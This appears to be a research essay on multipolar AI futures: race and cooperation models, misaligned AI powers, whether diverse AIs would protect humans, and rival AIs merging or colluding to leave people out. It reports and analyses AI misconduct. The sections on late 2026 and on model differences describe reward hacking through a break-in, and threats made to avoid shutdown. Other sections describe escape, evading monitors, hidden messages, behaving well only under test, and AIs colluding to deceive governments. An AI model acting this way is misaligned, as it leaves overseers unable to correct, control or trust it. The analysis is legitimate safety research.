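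Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when *se*/µ equals 1/*n*, so

*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

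With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the risk disappears for two teams and drops to 60% for five. A single team would take no risk because it would have no rivals.

Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The effect holds only if capability matters far more than corner-cutting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites later work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation moves a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

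The model gives some support to the case for a single power, but accidents are the only failure it includes. A team that built an obedient AI and used it to oppress everyone else would count as a success. Because the race has a single winner, the model also shows how a world of many human-directed powers might turn into a world with one power, which would be misaligned if the winner's gamble failed.

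### Whether rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint can each be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At high levels, restraint is still stable but racing is not.

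Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4% a year if they race and by 2% if they advance only as fast as safety research. Racing forever is better for both unless it carries a risk of disaster above about 2% a year. A 1% annual chance of catastrophe would not deter them, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

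In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival has a chance to respond. Armstrong and colleagues conclude instead that teams take fewer risks when they know less. The difference is probably one of timing. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up, but only if they can see it happen. Governments that hope to agree on a slowdown are more like these firms.

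Rivals may fail to trust each other even when neither would gain by cheating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development is faster but may ruin a company. Two companies that always play safe earn 59 each. With a 30% chance of ruin, a company that is always unsafe expects about 85 against a safe rival, so it has a reason to cheat. With a 70% chance, it expects only 36. But if both companies are already unsafe at that higher risk, each expects about 20, and one that switched to safety alone would earn 5.4, so neither has a reason to switch first even though both would earn more by switching together.

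### Herd's argument that obedient AI is still dangerous

Seth Herd thinks AI could still end in disaster even if every developer solves alignment and its AI does what it is told. In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, he argues that the earliest AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders instead of serving humanity in general, because people who run AI projects like power and an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and correct.

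Herd doubts that the first owner would perform a "pivotal act", a step that stops anyone else from building AGI. If progress is fairly gradual, the owner would have to sabotage other projects and monitor the world to prevent new ones. That could fail or lead to nuclear war, and many owners would not dare to try, so more and more people would get a self-improving AGI. Eventually somebody might tell theirs to hide, build factories underground or in space, and attack when it was ready. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the first to attack wins and the number of players keeps growing.

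The chance that at least one owner gives such an order rises with the number of owners. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the overall chance would be about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred.

One commenter thought the argument contradicted itself. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act is easy, since the attack is itself a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker can't stop others from building new AIs and displacing it. The reply was that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. Leaders might put it off until it was bloodier, and the person who finally did it might be the worst of the candidates. This answers the objection but weakens the claim, because an attack that might fail is less tempting.

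Another commenter doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. Others pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, which should include a warning if a fight would ruin everybody, and that everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. Herd himself had mentioned nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with nine nuclear states. These objections are strongest when an owner wants to survive and rule a livable world. They do little to address an owner who would accept almost any damage to win, and Herd fears that the most vicious player has the advantage.

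After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He hopes that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AI will be frightened enough to ban further AGI development, share the benefits, and then use their obedient AIs to design one that has good values and can rule by itself. That would replace many human-directed powers with a single power that humans no longer direct. If its values turned out to be wrong, people would be less able to correct the mistake than under any other arrangement.

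### Many powers that take orders from nobody

Suppose a city council votes to withdraw its police drones from a border. If people direct the drones' AI, the mayor passes on the order and the drones come home. If the AI is pursuing its own goals by holding the border, the drones will stay despite the vote and the mayor's order.

Political action generally works by persuading or replacing the people who give orders, as when diplomats persuade a president or voters elect a new one. If the rivals are misaligned AIs, the president's orders no longer determine what they do, so human institutions may survive intact and still have no effect on the contest.

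Rendall and colleagues also doubt that people could switch such systems off. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself, persuade people to leave it running, or hack critical systems to gain bargaining power. They quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". Rivalry between human states would make this easier, since an AI that escaped from one country might find shelter in another. If a single human power effectively controlled the whole world, the AI would have no rival state to shelter it.

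Humans would still have whatever leverage came from the AIs needing them, and they might join one AI against another. Laws might protect them too. Mohseni accepts that laws would keep people at least as well off as before AI if they stayed binding after humans lost their leverage. If people directed the AIs, a court could have obedient machines enforce its rulings. Misaligned AIs would obey the law only if they chose to or others forced them to, so people would depend on deals that the AIs made with each other, perhaps without them.

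### Mixed worlds and the passage between them

A world could also contain both kinds of power, as in the AI Futures Project scenario where the American government and the escaped Agent-4 compete for allies. People could then still influence at least one strong power through politics, but it would be competing with AIs that never had to wait for human approval. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that starts out aligned may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

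The balance could shift from people to AIs without any AI escaping. A commenter on Herd's post thought that humans would give AIs more and more autonomy as the AIs became able to use it, until most of the important players were AIs. The commenter found this more plausible than a war between human owners, although superintelligence might make people irrelevant before the handover was complete.

Gradual disempowerment could happen in a defence ministry. At first its AI drafts plans and officers choose among them. When a rival's AI begins to react within seconds, the ministry lets its own AI act unless an officer objects. Some years later the officers no longer understand the plans well enough to object. Each step makes sense while the AI is loyal. By the end, humans still direct the ministry only if the AI would obey an order that conflicted with its goals, and nobody will know whether it would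 until someone gives such an order.

Delegating decisions to AI may also change how rivals behave, even before any AI disobeys. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopt more extreme policies than people do in idealised AI development races. Results from such a game may not apply to governments, but if several governments took advice from similar models, they could lose the variety of human judgement that sometimes makes one side hesitate.

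Several powers could lose control of their AI systems together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of companies' use of language models through paid APIs, so many competing firms may depend on the same three suppliers. A hidden fault in one supplier's model could then leave dozens of firms directed by misaligned AI instead of people at about the same time, and those firms could hardly rescue one another.

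### Where late 2026 fits

The world of late 2026 most resembles the case of many human-directed powers. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that the one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president would not cooperate with China on AI safety. Anthropic has published two scenarios for US-China rivalry in 2028 and argues that democracies must lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, though it might start if it believed that the United States was.

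People at AI companies can still stop their systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said companies might have to pace AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the same in September, Fudenberg and Koh note, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible.

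Human direction, however, is far from perfect. *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) describes agents that used deception and tried to plant malicious code. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), though a count that large probably includes many minor faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score on a test that people had set, and OpenAI could stop them. They misbehaved within a human-directed power rather than becoming a power themselves.

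A clear sign of change would be an AI that kept running after its developer tried to shut it down, especially if it controlled computers or money that no person could take back. Another would be AI systems designing their successors when no one could understand or veto the result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that self-improving systems could put their own survival first and copy themselves to computers around the world.

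Slow delegation would be harder to spot, because leaders who always follow their AI's advice never find out whether it would obey them. Governments could test this by occasionally ordering an AI to do something it had advised against, such as handing a supply network back to human staff for a week. If the staff could no longer run the network, the government would have lost some control even if the AI obeyed at once. Outsiders might learn of this loss late, since companies often have more capable systems in-house than those they have released.

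## Whether many different AI value systems make a protector likely

If people lost control of several AI systems, they might still hope that one would take humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base part of their case for many AI powers on this hope. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, so a large population will contain some advocates for humans. They think humanity could survive as long as a "critical mass" of the AGIs is aligned.

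Having many AI powers helps only if their values really differ and a friendly minority can protect people from an unfriendly majority.

### The chance of at least one advocate

If ten AGIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Humans then have about a 65% chance of at least one advocate. With 22 independent AGIs, that chance would be about 90%.

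The AGIs would not be independent if their developers trained them in much the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten share one outcome, either all aligned or all misaligned. If they do, the chance of an advocate is 10%, the same as with one AGI. The overall chance is therefore 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65%, or about 38%. Adding more AGIs could not raise it above 55%.

Correlated alignment failure occurs when several developers' AIs turn out misaligned for the same reason. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the theoretical reasons for misalignment, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour in training, are not specific to one company's methods. It therefore advises developers to explain why a serious failure in a competitor's model would not also occur in their own.

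In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Finnveden pointed out that AIs with entirely different development histories might still all end up misaligned. This could happen without any shared cause if alignment is hard. For example, if each of ten independent AGIs had a 1% chance of being aligned, there would be less than a 10% chance that humans had an advocate.

### How alike today's models are

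Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, including 71 that had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

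Different models also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions, without giving them the answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three forecasts is only about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The comparison with humans is rough, because the models are old and the human figure comes from earlier research. But if alignment were correlated as strongly, which nobody has shown, the chance of an advocate among ten AGIs would be about 23%.

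The evidence on values is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew more capable, and suggests that overlapping training data is the cause. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the choices of ten leading models in 3,000 dilemmas and reports correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. But these correlations compare averages across ten broad values, which can hide disagreement about particular cases. The models' choices also matched those of 47 human participants almost perfectly, so this convergence could be good for humans. However, the values that models professed in a questionnaire predicted their choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32, and the correlation for humans was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

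*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using a survey from moral psychology, it found that models relied on different moral foundations from each other and from people, and that the differences grew with capability. The method of comparison may explain part of the conflict. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that models' open-ended answers are nearly all alike. It found that much of the measured similarity arose because the models were answering the same prompt, but that some remained after accounting for this.

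Models differ much more in how they behave under pressure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios, many of which gave the model a reason to behave badly. The best model passed 90% of the scenarios and the worst passed 43%, and 78% of pairs of models differed significantly. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models simulated office jobs in which something, such as a planned shutdown, threatened the model's goals, and the model could avoid the threat by doing something harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1%, and no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

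Having several AI companies may add less variety than these figures suggest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which models ran competing businesses and emailed each other. About 13% of the emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims, some of which may have been honest mistakes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models all averaged between 11% and 15%, while model versions from the same company varied over four times as much as the company averages did.

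Some failures also appear in several companies' models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites tests set in fictional companies, in which models from more than one developer threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid replacement or shutdown. Petrova and Burden found that models from every developer in their study were weak at resisting deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

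The differences in behaviour give Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein some support, since they suggest that one developer's AI could turn out much better than another's. But doing no harm in an office simulation doesn't show that a model would defend people against other AIs, when doing so could require sacrifices and put it in danger.

### How many advocates humans would need

The case for variety also depends on how many aligned AGIs it takes to protect people. The table gives the chance of having enough of them, assuming ten equally strong AGIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned.

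| Aligned AGIs needed out of ten | Ten independent AGIs | Ten AGIs with an even chance of a shared outcome | A single winner, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

Variety improves the odds if one or two aligned AGIs are enough to protect humans. If humans need three out of ten, they would do slightly better with a single winner. A larger population would lower the odds further if humans still needed the same share. With 100 independent AGIs, the chance that at least 30 are aligned is below one in a million. By the law of large numbers, the aligned share of a large population will almost certainly be close to a tenth.

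### Why one caring AI may not be enough

Mohseni argues that a single well-aligned AI could not protect humans for long, contrary to a suggestion by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The argument extends Mohseni's bargaining model to several AIs that all care about people to some degree.

If several AIs value human welfare, it is a public good that benefits all of them, no matter which one provides it. If one AI feeds a city, every other AI that wants the city's people to live well gets what it wants without giving anything, so each would rather another AI did it. Mohseni proves that, in equilibrium, an AI gives to humans only if every AI that cares more about them has already given all it has.

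The AIs that give the most to humans also grow the slowest. Suppose a caring AI owns 40 units of resources and an indifferent one owns 60. Each earns 10% a year on what it owns, and humans need a third of their combined earnings. In the first year the caring AI earns 4 units, gives 3.3 to humans and keeps 0.7, while the indifferent AI keeps all 6 it earns. After four years the caring AI's share of resources has fallen from 40% to 32%, and even its entire income no longer covers what humans need.

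Mohseni's general result assumes that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If at least one AI with resources cares too little about people, the human share eventually falls to or below the level people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

The example would end differently if humans needed a fixed amount of resources rather than a share of the total. If they needed 3.3 units every year, the caring AI could provide that forever, and its share of resources would settle at about 10%. One protector might therefore be enough if economic growth meant that supporting people took only a small part of total resources. But an AI with a tenth of all resources would be poorly placed to defend people from attack.

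Similar values can also help. If all the AIs care equally about humans, each can give them the same fraction of its income, so no AI falls behind the others and the human share does not shrink. Similar training makes it less likely that at least one AI is friendly, but if the shared values are good, it also makes the protection more likely to last.

### When misaligned variants take over

Developers copy and modify AI systems, and some variants spread faster than others. Mohseni models a population in which aligned variants leave humans a share *x*ₐ of their resources, misaligned variants leave nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

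σ*q* < *x*ₐ

so the expected penalty must be at least as large as the share that aligned variants give up. Suppose aligned variants leave humans a third and monitors take half the resources of any misaligned variant they catch. Catching 60% of them is not enough, because the expected penalty is only 30%. Catching 80% raises it to 40%, and the misaligned variants die out.

Monitoring becomes less reliable if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because in the model misaligned monitors catch nobody. If *q*₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned and *z* is the misaligned share of the population, the actual rate is *q*₀(1 − *z*). This creates a tipping point at

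*z*† = 1 − *x*ₐ/(σ*q*₀)

With *x*ₐ at a third, σ at 0.5 and *q*₀ at 0.8, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than about 17% of all AIs and take over if they make up more. Monitors that took everything from the variants they caught would raise this tipping point to 58%.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, 90% of the AGIs are misaligned. If all are equally strong, that is past the tipping point, which is 67% even with perfect detection and total confiscation. The friendly tenth could survive only by leaving humans less than a tenth of their resources. If monitors from outside the AI population always caught 80% of misaligned variants and took half their resources, those variants would die out even from a starting share of 90%. Mohseni therefore recommends outside monitors, but they would need enough power to punish AIs that held most of the world's resources.

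Mohseni also simulates selection as AI becomes more capable and less dependent on people. At the start, 80% of the AIs care about humans almost as much as possible. If the mix of AI variants never changes, average human wellbeing drops below its pre-AI level once the AIs could produce about 78% of their output without human help. With fast selection, the drop comes at about 36%. These numbers depend on the chosen settings, but faster selection makes the decline come earlier.

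### Why protectors might still prevail

People currently decide which AI variants spread, which resembles breeding domestic animals more than natural selection. Developers can retire a model that behaves badly and customers can stop using it, and Mohseni counts both as sanctions. There is some evidence that this works. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 4.2% of runs, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 7% to 0.2% between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

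But developers also select for cost. Small models are cheap to use widely, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model misbehaved in 18.5% of runs, more than the full-sized one. Developers can remove only the faults they detect. Most importantly, their selection would stop once people lost control, which is when people would need a protector. Good selection before then could raise the 10% figure considerably, but it could not keep the AIs' values from changing afterwards.

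A protector might also be stronger than its rivals. Mohseni's tipping point concerns the share of resources that misaligned AIs hold, not their number. If one aligned AGI owned half the world's resources and nine misaligned ones shared the rest, *z* would be 50%, below the 58% tipping point. Kokotajlo likewise thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, while weaker misaligned ones might be tolerable.

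He doubts that this will happen by itself, because making an AI trustworthy takes extra time and effort, often called an alignment tax. He expects it to set a company back by more than three months, so the best-behaved AI would tend not to be the strongest. Davidson was less worried about such delays, because he thinks the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build, so a protector that was six months behind would still have time to respond. If he is right, one company that solved alignment could make a large difference even if its competitors did not.

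Some people expect partly aligned AIs to form a natural coalition because they all care about humans at least a little, while misaligned AIs with unrelated goals have no more in common with each other than with people. The misaligned AIs might form an opposing alliance, but only out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The argument holds even if no AI is perfectly aligned. Petrova and Burden's results fit it fairly well, since their models' scores ranged continuously from poor to good instead of splitting into two groups.

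A coalition of AIs that care about people could overcome the public-good problem if its members could hold each other to equal contributions, but it would still need to be strong enough to protect people. If three of ten equally strong AGIs cared about people, they would have 30% of the total strength, which is enough only if the other seven cannot make deals with each other.

Even a victory might not restore human influence. Britain and France went to war in 1939 over the invasion of Poland, and their side won. Poland then spent more than four decades under Soviet domination, because the Soviet Union was one of the winners. Partly aligned AIs could similarly save people's lives and then decide the future among themselves. *Utility Engineering* reports that more capable models were less willing to accept changes to their values, which would be a serious drawback if people hoped to correct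 their protector later.

### What researchers could measure

The most useful measurement would be how often AIs from different developers misbehave in the same situations, which average rates do not show. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of scenarios. If their failures are independent, both will misbehave in about 4% of scenarios. If both misbehave in 15%, the correlation is about 0.69, and a second developer adds little protection. Kim and colleagues have already compared errors this way, and researchers could do the same with scenarios like those of Zhang and colleagues, in which a model can gain by harming people.

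Researchers should also test whether models protect people from other AIs. They could let a model discover that another AI is deceiving its users, attach a penalty to reporting it, and see what the model does. Varying the other AI's developer would show whether models overlook faults that they share. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar AIs all miss a fault, their agreement looks like successful checking. Approval from three similar models may therefore provide little more evidence than approval from one.

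To estimate Mohseni's detection rate, testers could plant deliberately misaligned models among ordinary ones and count how many the monitors catch. Repeating this with more capable models would show whether detection gets harder, and comparing AI monitors with human-led teams would show how much outside monitoring adds. No company could do all this alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that no single party can carry out the measures needed to manage failures that spread across many AI systems.

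If models from every major developer failed in the same test scenarios, that would be strong evidence against counting on a protector. Good behaviour from all of them would be weaker evidence for counting on one, because a capable misaligned AI might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

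## Whether rival AI systems would strike deals that leave humans out

For three friendly AGIs out of ten to protect people, the other seven must not unite against them. Humans who hope to side with one AI against another also need those two AIs not to ally with each other. Some people doubt that rival AIs would stay divided, because advanced AIs might find it far easier to reach agreements with each other than with humans.

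### How two AIs could merge

The most complete agreement would be a merger. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. Merging avoids those problems, but somebody has to supervise the merged company's employees, who still have interests of their own.

AIs might avoid the work of supervision too. Two AIs would build a third, give it the goal of maximizing a weighted average of their own goals, and hand over all their information and physical assets to it. They would have to check the new AI's goals only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running.

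Let U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies the first and the second AI. The successor then chooses whatever maximizes

U = *w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first AI's goals. Human wishes count only if U₁ or U₂ already includes them.

Both AIs could prefer such a deal to a fight. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen imagines a conflict that a stronger AI has a 40% chance of winning and a weaker one a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that it destroys both. Suppose they instead build a successor that spends 80% of all resources on the stronger AI's goals and 20% on the weaker one's. The table compares the results, counting full control of all resources as 1.

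| | Stronger AI | Weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Merger, if value is proportional to resources | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Merger, if value is the square root of the share | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Each AI does at least twice as well by merging, because merging removes the chance that both perish. The gain is larger in the last row, where the first resources an AI gets are worth more to it than later ones.

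The weights in the formula differ from the shares. In the square-root case, a weight of two thirds on the stronger AI's goals produces the 80% share. In the proportional case, the successor would spend everything on whichever goal had the larger weight, since each unit spent there would add more to its score. The AIs would then have to write the split directly into the successor's goals, or draw lots with an 80% chance that the successor would serve only the stronger AI.

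### From many powers to one

A completed merger turns a multipolar world into a unipolar one without a war. Before the merger, people whom one AI treats badly can turn to the other for help. Afterwards, the successor controls the assets of both. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, because that would give them the largest gains from cooperation.

AIs that cannot merge might agree to rewrite themselves to pursue one combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that each has done so. Under Bostrom's broad definition, such a group would be one power even if its members stayed separate. Dai noted that this process might stop at two groups, because no third party would be left to vouch for either. If only three of five AIs merged, the world would still have three powers, and humans could still seek help from the two that had stayed out.

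Mergers could also undermine the legal protection some people hope for. Hanson compared humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who respect their property. If the laws that protected humans also kept peace among the robots, the robots would have their own reasons to maintain them. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post, Dai objected that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs make contracts and sue has the same weakness, because an AI that had merged with its rivals would have only humans left to contract with or sue.

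Dai also argued that an AI that people can shut down or change would seemingly be unable to merge with one that they cannot. The AI outside human control would have no reason to hand its resources to a successor that humans could switch off. Other AIs could therefore leave out the one most loyal to people, which would give its developer a competitive reason to remove the off-switch.

One AI could also replace many without any deal. Companies stop growing at some point, partly because the work of coordinating people grows faster than their number. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai pointed out that a company staffed by copies of one AGI, all loyal to its chief executive, would avoid most of that work. A country might put its whole economy under a single AGI for the same reason, and outcompete countries that refused to. This could happen even if nobody could write the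 AIs' goals as a formula.

### Who can take part in the negotiations

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks rival superintelligences would leave humans out of their deals even if they disliked each other more than they disliked people. He suggests that very capable AIs might come to reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would agree to, which would let them cooperate without exchanging messages. They might also solve alignment for themselves, specify their goals exactly and build a joint successor. Humans who had not solved alignment could not join them, because they could not specify their own values or check that the successor had them. If the AIs needed to talk in secret, they could hide messages in ordinary text or computer code.

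Ruthenis finds all this plausible but thinks the argument does not need it. He thinks powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together because they can talk to each other more often and more precisely than to the weak. He imagines a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other, and one nation takes the offer seriously. But its diplomats meet the other nation's diplomats many times before they meet the tribe again. They hint at the tribe's offer to win small concessions, and the other nation works out what is going on and makes them a better offer. By the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations have agreed on how to divide the land.

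AIs could negotiate faster than any diplomats. Suppose two AIs exchange one proposal a second, while a group of governments needs a week to agree on each change to its offer. In three months, the AIs can make about 7.8 million proposals and the governments about 13. The AIs can settle hundreds of issues individually, trading a loss on one for a gain on another, while the governments are still offering a single package.

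Colonial history supports Ruthenis only in part. European empires spent much of their effort fighting each other, and some peoples did much better than others by choosing the right ally. But rivals have also made peace without consulting those who fought beside them, as Britain and the United States did in 1783 when they left the Iroquois out of their treaty. Ruthenis's argument is most convincing when rivals can talk throughout their conflict and have a good idea of who would win it. It is weaker when they are unsure of each other's strength, because an ally with local knowledge or a few extra factories could decide the result.

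### A merger that looks like a peace treaty

*AI 2027* describes such a deal in its bad ending. In early 2028, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned, with somewhat different goals. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in its place, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments give their AIs a larger military role.

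In 2029 the governments agree to end the arms build-up. The AIs propose the treaty's central term, that both of them be replaced by a successor called Consensus-1, whose goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together. International monitors watch each country install it on its chips, but they cannot see that Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of its misaligned designers.

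The scenario also explains how two countries that distrust each other could get through the handover. Suppose each has 100 units of infrastructure, and one breaks the agreement when the successor is running 30 of its units. The cheating country has 70 units left to fight those 30 and all 100 of its opponent's. This works less well if the countries are unequal. A country with three times as much infrastructure as its rival would still be stronger than everything against it until it had converted a third of its machines, so the weaker country would want it to convert first. Either country might hide data centres, but once the successor ran most of a country's machines, it could search for them.

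Governments could use similar technology while remaining separate. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes treaties that AGIs would enforce. Two countries would agree to give every military and police AI and robot on both sides the goal of upholding the treaty. To check the other's machines, each country would need much better tools for reading an AI's goals from its weights. Both might want such a treaty, even a temporary one, to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

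A treaty of this kind would leave two powers that could still compete over everything it did not cover. If people directed both sides, they could use it to protect their own influence, for example by guaranteeing elections or a right to amend the terms. If misaligned AIs wrote it, the robots would enforce an agreement in which humans had no part. The tools that would let governments trust each other would also make it easier for rival AIs to cooperate. Whether the tools helped people would depend on who controlled the AIs when the tools arrived.

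People might also get a share through an AI that negotiates for them. In the AI Futures Project scenario about competing AIs, the escaped Agent-4 and its Chinese ally Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they offer a settlement to Elara-3, the aligned American AI. Deep-2 would get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter to look after for the United States and its allies. The AI Futures Project explains that the two misaligned AIs can demand more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and dislikes gambling.

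The deal leaves most governments out. The White House knows about the division of space, but China's leaders do not, and they later lose power. The scenario's author first tried an ending without a jointly built enforcer, and then one in which the enforcer upheld a treaty that served many nations. Both ran into problems, but he was unsure whether the cause was something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

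### Why rivals might fight anyway

Human rivals have often gone to war when both would have done better with a settlement. James Fearon, whose work Mohseni draws on, explained this with two obstacles to bargaining, private information and the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies them to states racing to build superintelligence. In its first example, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. If war would cost each side 10% of what is at stake, Strongland can expect to end up with 70% and Weakville with 10%. Both should then prefer any settlement that gives Strongland between 70% and 90%.

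Private information can make such a settlement impossible. Suppose Strongland thinks its chance of winning is 90%, while Weakville, which has a secret weapon, puts its own chance at 40%. After the cost of war, Strongland expects to get 80 from fighting and Weakville expects 30, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. Weakville could reveal the weapon, but then Strongland might find a way to counter it. If Weakville only claimed to have the weapon, Strongland might not believe it, because Weakville has a reason to exaggerate.

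The commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when both sides have complete information, because one side may prefer to fight now if the other will be much stronger next year. The essay describes this as the more serious obstacle in a race to superintelligence. A fast-growing AI would create this problem for other AIs as well as for humans.

A jointly built successor could remove both obstacles, since the AIs that built it would have no separate strength left to hide or use later. But Gatlen doubts that they could build it quickly. A weaker AI would be unable to tell whether the stronger one had hidden a fault in the successor, so it would demand better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than the stronger AI would accept.

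The AIs would also have to find their own goals before they could combine them. A neural network's values are spread throughout it. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that even Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them with 99% accuracy. The number is only an intuition, but during a delay that long, humans might notice what was going on, or another developer might build an AI stronger than either. An AI unsure of the result might also hesitate to make itself obsolete, as Gatlen expects Agent-4 to hesitate before creating Agent-5.

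Gatlen suggests a simpler deal, in which the AIs draw lots and the loser deletes itself. With the odds in the earlier example, the stronger AI would survive 80% of the time. This deal needs no successor, but each AI would want proof that the other had kept no hidden copy, and there would be no stronger party to enforce the result. Like a merger, the draw would leave one power.

The AIs might find cruder ways to hold each other to a deal. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and China's AI first mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout one company, so that neither can seize power without the other. The later settlement with Elara-3 requires governments to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity at first, while factories spend months making chips that can run only the enforcer. If AIs needed human governments to do this work, people could delay or refuse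 it, but they would have to understand what they were building. In the scenario, most governments think they are carrying out an ordinary arms treaty.

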